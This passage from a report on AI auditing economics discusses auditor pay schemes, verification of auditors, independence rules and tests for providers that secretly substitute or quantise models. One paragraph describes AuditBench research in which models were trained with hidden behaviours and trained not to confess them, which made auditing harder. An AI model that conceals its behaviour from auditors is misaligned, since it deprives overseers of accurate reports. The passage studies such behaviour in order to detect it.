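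The government can pay auditors in two ways. A bounty pays only for catching an unsafe company. "Vigilant" pay goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back from any auditor who fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant pay: good auditor | Vigilant pay: poor auditor |
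|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. If companies behave well only when they face a good auditor, that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. It prevents the harm but loses money, so auditors stop investing and companies stop being safe. The bounty can even reward incompetence, because companies would cheat under a poor auditor. If that auditor caught 30 percent of unsafe companies, it would earn 0.36 units.

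Vigilant pay solves this by rewarding the auditor for the absence of undetected flaws. If P is the payment, x is the extra cost of being a good auditor, and d is a poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company, good auditing pays when

P > x / (1 − d²).

The chance is squared because each auditor oversees two competing companies and has to catch both to keep its payment. With x at 1, P has to exceed 1 if poor auditors catch no unsafe companies (d = 0), and 1.33 if they catch half (d = 0.5).

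Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy whatever has worked for others. Under the bounty, auditors do not invest in quality, and companies behave as if there were no auditors. Under vigilant pay, many but not all auditors become good, because once companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a poor auditor earns six times as much as a good one (top row of the table). Auditor quality then falls until companies start taking risks again.

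*Both eyes open* (2024), the published version of the paper, calls bounties "Adversarial Incentives" and makes the same recommendation. The recommendation applies to auditors whose quality companies can observe. A developer can't adjust in this way to each member of an anonymous crowd, so the model is not an argument against bounties for ordinary users.

Vigilant pay depends on the government finding out about the flaws that auditors miss, a requirement that is hard to meet. In the model, the government always finds out. If it did so only a tenth of the time, a poor auditor that caught nothing would usually keep its money, and by a simple extension of the formula, the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies themselves. They also warn that auditors may not want to enter a business in which one missed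 flaw could ruin them.

The model also includes the downside of slowing companies down when the risks are small. Using rough values for language models, chosen only as an illustration, Bova and colleagues expect paid auditing to slow companies unnecessarily more often than it prevents harm. Those values leave out harm to people other than the developer. When the researchers add large harms of that kind, the benefits of auditing grow and the downside of unnecessary caution becomes relatively small. The second version is more relevant to the dosing chatbot, because almost all the harm falls on users.

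### Who checks the auditor?

Both the Gujarat system and vigilant pay rely on somebody to verify the auditor's work. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) examines how much this affects the auditor's effort, using a model about company accounts. An auditor examines an investment project that may be bad, and a stakeholder who represents all the investors can then verify the auditor's report. If verification shows that the auditor approved a bad project, the auditor suffers a loss.

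Translated to AI, the auditor's best effort is

e = q × D × v / k.

Here e is the chance that the auditor detects a flaw if there is one, and q is the chance that the model is flawed. v is the chance that verification exposes the auditor's mistake, D is the auditor's loss if it does, and k measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. Because the terms multiply, an auditor that nobody will ever check (v = 0) has no reason in this model to do any work, however large the fine.

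Auditors' reports can be verified by peer review or public inspection. In peer review, which the American accounting profession relied on until 2002, fellow auditors use their expertise to judge which reports look suspicious. Public inspection then replaced peer review for companies with publicly traded shares, and its inspectors commit in advance to a certain amount of checking. Gao and colleagues treat these as pure cases, in which peer reviewers have expert judgement but make no commitment, while inspectors make a commitment but have no special information.

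The table shows an example calculated from their equations. The example assumes that half of all models are flawed, D/k is 0.8, and the stakeholder's loss from a flaw is 0.8 times its own cost factor for verification.

| Who verifies the auditor | Chance that verification finds a missed flaw | Chance that the auditor finds a flaw | Chance that a flaw escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no special information, who decides after seeing the report | 37% | 15% | 54% |
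| Someone with no special information, who commits in advance | 48% | 19% | 42% |
| An expert who always knows when a report is wrong | 80% | 32% | 14% |

Committing in advance to re-check reports helps because a stakeholder who waits to read a clean report will be tempted to skip the check and save the money, and the auditor knows this. Expertise helps more than commitment if it is good enough, because the expert can concentrate on suspicious reports, but commitment is better when the expert is weak. Gao and colleagues also find that commitment becomes more attractive relative to expertise as verification gets more expensive, which is an argument for fixed re-check rates in AI auditing, like Gujarat's 20 percent.

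When auditors face stiffer penalties, someone who decides whether to verify after seeing the report will verify less, because they expect the auditor to be more careful. Someone who commits in advance will verify more, because each check now has a stronger effect on the auditor.

Assuming a single stakeholder is convenient when modeling investors, but it describes a chatbot's users poorly. Users leave it to one another to check the auditor, just as they leave it to one another to test the model. With v close to zero, the formula predicts that the auditor will do almost nothing, even though the users as a group would gladly pay for verification.

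The model allows for lazy auditors, but it assumes that they always report what they find and that nobody rewards them for ignoring problems. Auditors in Gujarat were both lazy and under pressure to please their clients, so the formula probably understates the need for verification when the developer chooses the auditor.

### What the auditor gets to see

Even an honest, diligent and well-paid auditor can miss a flaw if the developer limits its access. Suppose the dosing chatbot gets 1 percent of children's doses wrong. If the developer allows time for 100 questions about children, the auditor has a 37 percent chance of seeing no errors. With 500 questions, the chance is below 1 percent. The developer can therefore improve its chance of a clean report by shortening the audit.

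More access can also correct mistakes that make a model look worse than it is. An auditor who sees only the chatbot's answers may blame the model for an error that came from an outdated dosing table the developer had connected to it. With the records, the auditor could trace the error to the table, and the developer would know what to repair.

Developers currently set most of the terms of outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors usually get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says in a technical report that its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their own, which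 leaves the firms to judge when an outside assessment is appropriate.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and covers risks across the company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

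These levels would stop a developer from presenting two days of supervised testing as a full audit. But they would not give the auditor more access, and a developer that expects bad results could choose a low level. A customer should therefore ask why a developer chose level one when it could have had a level-two audit.

An auditor that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. A charity or a government institute may have its own funding, but developers can refuse it early access unless the law gives it a right to test models before release. If early access brings an auditor $1 million a year in grants, and a harsh report has a 10 percent chance of ending that access, the report costs the auditor $100,000 a year on average, which is more than many auditors would lose by offending a paying client.

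The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised should be able to see much more than an outside auditor, but working beside the people they assess makes it harder to stay independent. Their freedom to publish matters as much as their access, because an evaluator who can report a flaw only to the company helps the developer, and perhaps its users, but leaves outsiders relying on the company's own account.

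### Independence rules for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to limit these pressures. Most of them address the same weaknesses as the Gujarat reforms, but less forcefully.

| Weakness | Remedy in Gujarat | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm picks its auditor | Random assignment | Standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor |
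| The audited firm pays | A central pool and a flat fee | Disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay |
| Nobody checks the auditor | Re-checks of 20 percent of readings | An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation |
| Accuracy earns nothing | A bonus for accurate readings | Published assessments of auditors' quality |

They would also impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Otherwise an auditor might go easy on a company that could later hire her. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming tests the company had selected. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.

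Disclosure is the weakest of these remedies. A reader who learns that the developer paid the auditor $50,000 knows to be cautious, but not whether the report is wrong or by how much. In Gujarat, everyone already knew who paid for the audits, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but this knowledge did not improve them.

The proposed auditor of auditors resembles the American board that has inspected accounting firms since the 2002 reform. Gao and colleagues review research finding that the board's inspections have made financial reports more credible. The evidence is mixed, however, and one study found the improvement mainly at the four largest accounting firms. Inspections also appear to burden small auditors disproportionately and push some out of the market. AI auditing has few established firms, so an expensive inspection system could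 leave developers with even fewer to choose from.

Several people who work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, helped write the AI proposals. They know the practical obstacles better than most, but their employers might gain from a rule requiring developers to be audited. That is a reason for someone other than auditors to settle the details, though not a reason to reject the proposals, several of which would restrict auditors.

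### When the law requires an audit

A law can make a company buy an audit without making anyone want a thorough one. Plants in Gujarat were legally required to buy audits from 1996. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet in each year of the experiment between 26 and 36 percent of plants in each group submitted none. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Many of the plants that complied bought the cheapest report they could get.

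The regulator expected the audits to be inaccurate, so it only skimmed them. Industry then asked the high court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports. The court refused, but the complaint was reasonable, since plants had to pay for reports that nobody believed or used.

The developer of the dosing chatbot would face a similar choice if a law required an annual audit and accepted any certified auditor. A lenient audit might cost $10,000 and a strict one $50,000. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the chatbot is flawed, and that the government re-checks one audit in five. A developer that buys the lenient audit then has a 4 percent chance of being caught with a false clean report. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million before the strict audit was cheaper. If the government re-checked every audit, the penalty would only have to exceed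 $200,000.

Platforms pay for their yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which keeps a financial tie between auditor and client. American companies also continued to choose and pay their financial auditors after Congress passed a reform in 2002. The reform added oversight of auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the reform did not include this.

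Buyers and insurers may have stronger reasons than developers to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and settle which AI risks insurers may exclude. If the dosing chatbot had a 20 percent chance of a flaw, an insurer that covered all 10,000 users would expect to pay out $2 million. It could easily justify spending $50,000 on a strict audit and $5,000 on verifying it, because it would bear the users' combined loss. It would not have this reason to audit for harms that its policy excluded.

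## How much would cheaper tests help?

If a new tool cuts the cost of auditing the dosing chatbot from $20 to $2, the benefit predicted by the formulas for a large user base depends on whether the developer reacts.

| | $20 audit | $2 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate fixed at 20%: chance that nobody tests | 10% | 1% |
| Flaw rate fixed at 20%: expected number of testers | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Developer responds: flaw rate | 4% | 0.4% |
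| Developer responds: chance that someone finds a given flaw | 50% | 50% |

With a fixed flaw rate, each user has $200 at stake. When an audit costs $20, she stops auditing once she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone else will do it. At $2, she keeps auditing until that chance reaches 99 percent.

If the developer can respond, cheaper audits reduce flaws without producing more audits, as they did with a single user. At a flaw rate of 4 percent, users with a $2 audit would catch 95 percent of flawed releases, so the developer repairs more models until flaws are so rare that users have less reason to audit. The chance of an audit stays at g/F, which doesn't depend on the cost of auditing. Counting audits would therefore wrongly suggest that the tool had achieved nothing. In practice auditing might rise too, as inspections did in Rauhut's second experiment.

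If 5 percent of chatbots were flawed despite their developers' best efforts, cheaper audits would raise the chance that someone finds a given chatbot's flaw from 60 to 96 percent, but they couldn't lower the 5 percent rate.

These calculations treat c as a single number, but it includes computing, the tester's time and the work of confirming that an apparent flaw is real. A new tool may reduce only one of these.

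### Testing which model a provider serves

Model substitution, in which a provider serves a different and usually cheaper model than the one it advertises, is a good case for studying cheap tests. Whether a provider runs the advertised model has a yes-or-no answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a dose is dangerously wrong. Providers also have a clear financial motive to substitute. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, according to *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A reseller that charges for Sol and secretly serves Luna saves $9.50 per million.

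*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. These resellers attract people who find official access too expensive or can't get it in their country. The researchers tested 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed a test that compares a service's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. A failed test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and the researchers chose popular resellers, so the failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

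Customers can run such tests with black-box access because language models differ in how often they give each answer. When asked to pick a number at random, for example, different models pick different numbers most often. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated detection as comparing a sample from the suspect service with one from a copy known to be genuine. In Miao and colleagues' version, the tester asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test measures how unlikely the difference between the two sets of answers would be if both came from the same model. A final step combines the five results so that four weak discrepancies don't dilute a strong one.

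Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 40 percent of its replies and the cheaper model picks it in 20 percent. In 50 replies, the genuine model would pick it about 20 times, give or take three or four. A service that picks it only ten times is probably running something else.

Miao and colleagues tried 240 combinations of advertised and substituted models. For the four advertised models whose costs they analysed, a test of 250 requests was right more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The sample from the genuine model takes 5,000 requests and costs up to 96 cents, but testers can reuse it.

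The customers most at risk of model substitution may be unable to collect that sample, since many use a reseller because they lack official access. Someone else has to collect it, publish it and replace it when the model changes. The sample is therefore a public good, although it costs unusually little to produce.

### Where black-box tests fail

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the reseller serves the cheaper model for only a fifth of requests, the share of 7s falls from 40 to 36 percent. In 50 replies, that is a drop from 20 to 18, which could easily be chance. Detecting it as reliably as before would take about 1,250 replies to that question, 25 times as many. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another test, calls small shares the economically relevant case because they save the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged.

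As the substituted share shrinks, the number of requests needed to detect it grows more slowly if the cheaper model sometimes gives replies that the genuine one almost never gives. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that the number is then roughly inversely proportional to the share, so detecting substitution in a fifth of requests takes about five times as many as detecting full substitution. The paper's method, IRIS, also calculates in advance how many requests it needs. It detected 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that were distinct enough to qualify.

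A provider can also save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried several ways to detect this.

| Evidence | Result for quantised models |
|---|---|
| Software trained to recognise a model's style | 49–52% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | It may name its family, but it rarely gives reliable details of its size or precision |
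| Comparing samples of text | When 20% of answers came from the quantised model, detection was about as rare as false alarms |
| Scores on standard tests | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised version 77.8% |
| The probabilities a model assigns to each token | Much more sensitive, but many providers withhold them and the tester needs her own copy of the model |

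The difference in test scores is so small that an auditor drawing questions at random would need roughly 250,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Dishonest providers can also take countermeasures that make all of these tests less reliable.

Newer tests are more sensitive, but they also pick up differences that don't show a provider cheated. IRIS flagged differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers offering the same model, which the paper attributes to real differences in precision and software. Customers may still care about those differences. Miao and colleagues likewise found that a minor change of settings could make some models fail their test even though the provider was serving the right one.

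Cheap tests also lead to more false alarms, because more people run them. Miao and colleagues set their test to flag an honest service about 5 percent of the time, so if 1,000 customers of an honest provider each ran it, about 50 would get a false alarm. A second test would clear nearly all of those alarms. But if the provider had harmlessly changed a setting, the service could fail the test every time, and someone would have to find out why.

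### Making the provider prove it

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check the computation itself. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a system with four steps:

1. The provider publishes a code derived from the model it claims to run. The code reveals nothing about the model but commits the provider to it, because a different model would not match.
2. For every answer, the provider keeps a small record of the calculation, about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, and sends the user a code that commits it to that record.
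3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving the answers, it identifies itself and demands proof.
4. The provider repeats the calculation at full precision and proves how far the original strayed from it, without revealing the model.

An honest provider's results also differ slightly from the expected values, because computer chips round numbers differently. With Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a set threshold for 0.017 percent of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7 percent when it used lower precision and 11 percent when it substituted a smaller model.

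The guarantee concerns a provider that cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. Suppose the proof exposes a dishonest answer only 1 percent of the time, slightly less often than Guo and colleagues measured for lower precision. Each audited request then has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flagged. The auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider if at least four are flagged. This gives the auditor at least a 30 percent chance of catching the cheating provider each day, so the provider's chance of going undetected for a month is about one in 44,000. An honest provider has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being rejected on a given day, although that figure relies on a statistical extrapolation because false alarms were too rare to observe.

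Substituting a smaller model is far riskier for the provider, since the proof detected at least 42 percent of the smaller model's answers. But a provider that uses lower precision on 1 percent of requests would have only about a one-in-4,000 chance of rejection each day.

The number of audits doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves. Keeping records slows its service by 0.3 to 1 percent, and each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Producing 3,000 proofs would add little to the work of a company that answers a billion requests a day, but for one that answers 100,000 a day, it would take 12 to 27 times as long as its ordinary work, though on different processors. The system therefore suits large providers better than the small resellers that customers have most reason to suspect. A reseller that only forwards requests to another company couldn't produce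 the proof without that company's help.

The provider bears the cost of records and proofs and must also help set the thresholds. The auditor has to be honest and needs money for its requests, but Guo and colleagues don't say who should provide it. Their prototype produces its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor, so users would have to trust the chip. Even then, the proof would show only that the provider ran the model it had committed to, so a chatbot that gives wrong doses would pass if it was the advertised one.

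*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that requires less of the provider once the service is running. An auditor prepares a hidden statistical mark for each model, and the provider adds this mark to the short reasoning summaries that accompany answers. The auditor can later check a summary for the mark without seeing the provider's records. But if the provider generates summaries and answers separately, a genuine summary doesn't show that the answer is genuine.

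### Making dishonesty less profitable

A customer with a very large number of questions can limit cheating by making providers compete. In a scheme by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, she announces the rules in advance and then divides her questions among several phases:

- In the trial, every provider answers a batch of questions, and she scores each one by the average value of its answers minus what she paid.
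- The best provider then gets most of the remaining questions and learns the runner-up's score. If its own average falls clearly below that score, it loses the work.
- At the end, providers get batches that nobody monitors. The winner receives one of these only if it kept up its performance, and the trial results affect how many further questions each provider gets.

The profit from the unmonitored batches rewards providers for honesty, though these batches look wasteful because providers will answer them as cheaply as they can and charge the maximum. A provider that cheats in the trial gives up more profit at the end than it gains, and a winner that lets its standards slip forfeits its final batch.

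Suppose the best provider's answers are worth 10 cents each after payment and the runner-up's are worth 8 cents. Over a million questions, the customer can expect close to $80,000, the "second-best" of the title. The winner can keep most of the other $20,000 by using a cheaper model or padding its answers. More exactly, with T questions and a setting ε between 0 and ½, the customer receives at least

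u − O(T^(1−ε) log T + T^(2ε)),

where u is what the runner-up would be worth if it answered everything honestly. The O term is a shortfall that grows more slowly than T, so the loss per question shrinks towards zero. Cao and colleagues also prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee more, not even a small fixed fraction of the difference between the runner-up and the best. The customer's protection therefore depends on having a good runner-up.

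In a simulation with three providers and a million questions, the customer gained about 611,000 units from the best provider when that provider followed the theory's profitable strategy, compared with 808,000 when it was always honest.

The scheme assumes that providers don't collude, that they know how good their models are, that spending more on an answer makes it sufficiently better, and that the customer follows her own rules. It also needs a lot of questions. With three providers and the simulation's settings, the customer reserves about 15 batches under the formula for the trial and the rewards, before some adjustments. Those batches make up 6 percent of the questions if she has a million, but 95 percent if she has a thousand. Cao and colleagues suggest the scheme for businesses and for platforms that buy from many providers.

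The hardest requirement to meet for the dosing chatbot is that the customer can judge the value of every answer. The simulation used mathematical problems that a computer could mark, but a parent who could check every dose wouldn't need the chatbot.

### Letting AI agents do the work

AI agents can already do some auditing work cheaply. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent checked whether someone had trained a model to misbehave, which took several minutes and cost about $1. But the agent could see the training data, which an ordinary user can't. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent looked for mistakes in the tests used to evaluate AI. This cost about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a test with 500 tasks. A watchdog could use such an agent to check its own list of dosing questions.

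Measuring how much these agents miss is harder, because nobody knows all the flaws in a real model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training hidden behaviours into 56 models and having an agent look for them. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method. It did better when the models had learned the behaviour from artificial documents than from demonstrations, and further training the models not to confess made auditing harder.

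A cheap audit that misses many flaws can leave users worse off if they trust it too much. Suppose an automatic audit costs $2 but finds only 60 percent of the flaws that an evening of careful work would find. Somebody will almost always run the automatic audit, but if users stop testing by hand, the chance of missing a flaw rises from 10 to 41 percent. More users running the same tool won't help if it misses the same flaws every time.

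### Computing costs and confirmation

Running the model under test can cost much more than running the agent that examines it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using AI models has fallen while the overall cost of testing them has risen. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, now costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, which is a burden for small academic groups. *EarlyEval* (2026) explains that an agent may need dozens of steps to finish one task, each requiring at least one model call. It cites a cost of more than $2,200 to run the most expensive model once through another set of programming tasks.

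Costs vary widely between tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 per run for its cheapest test, but omits one run because it was expected to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight of the leaderboard's tests at about $800. With more recent models, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports $166 to $800 for 300 tasks on websites (55 cents to $2.67 per task). Having another model mark the results cost less than $4 in the cheaper runs, a tiny part of the expense.

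A chatbot that only answers questions is far cheaper to test. At $10 per million tokens, 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost $10. Labour was therefore the main expense in testing the dosing chatbot, and automation helps a great deal. Testing programming agents would still require a lot of computing. At *WebArena-Pro*'s prices per task, the roughly 7,600 tasks needed to detect a fall in the success rate from 70 to 67 percent would cost about $4,200 to $20,000, even if nobody charged for their time.

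Confirming a finding also takes human time. Suppose an agent audits the dosing chatbot for $2 in computing and flags 20 suspicious answers. At three minutes each, checking them against her dosing guide takes the user an hour, which she values at $10, so her audit costs $12 instead of $2. If the flaw rate is fixed, the higher cost raises the chance that nobody tests from 1 percent to 6 percent. If the developer responds, it raises the flaw rate from 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent, which erases more than half of the hoped-for improvement. If she sends all 20 answers to the developer unconfirmed, its staff have to check them, and they may already have more reports than they can sort.

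Researchers are trying to reduce the computing bill by using fewer tasks or by stopping a run once its outcome is predictable. These methods are useful for comparing agents' capabilities, but they can't shorten a search for rare flaws in the same way. The 300,000 random questions needed to find a one-in-100,000 flaw would cost about $1,500 for a chatbot with 500-token answers and about $166,000 for an agent at *WebArena-Pro*'s lowest price per task.
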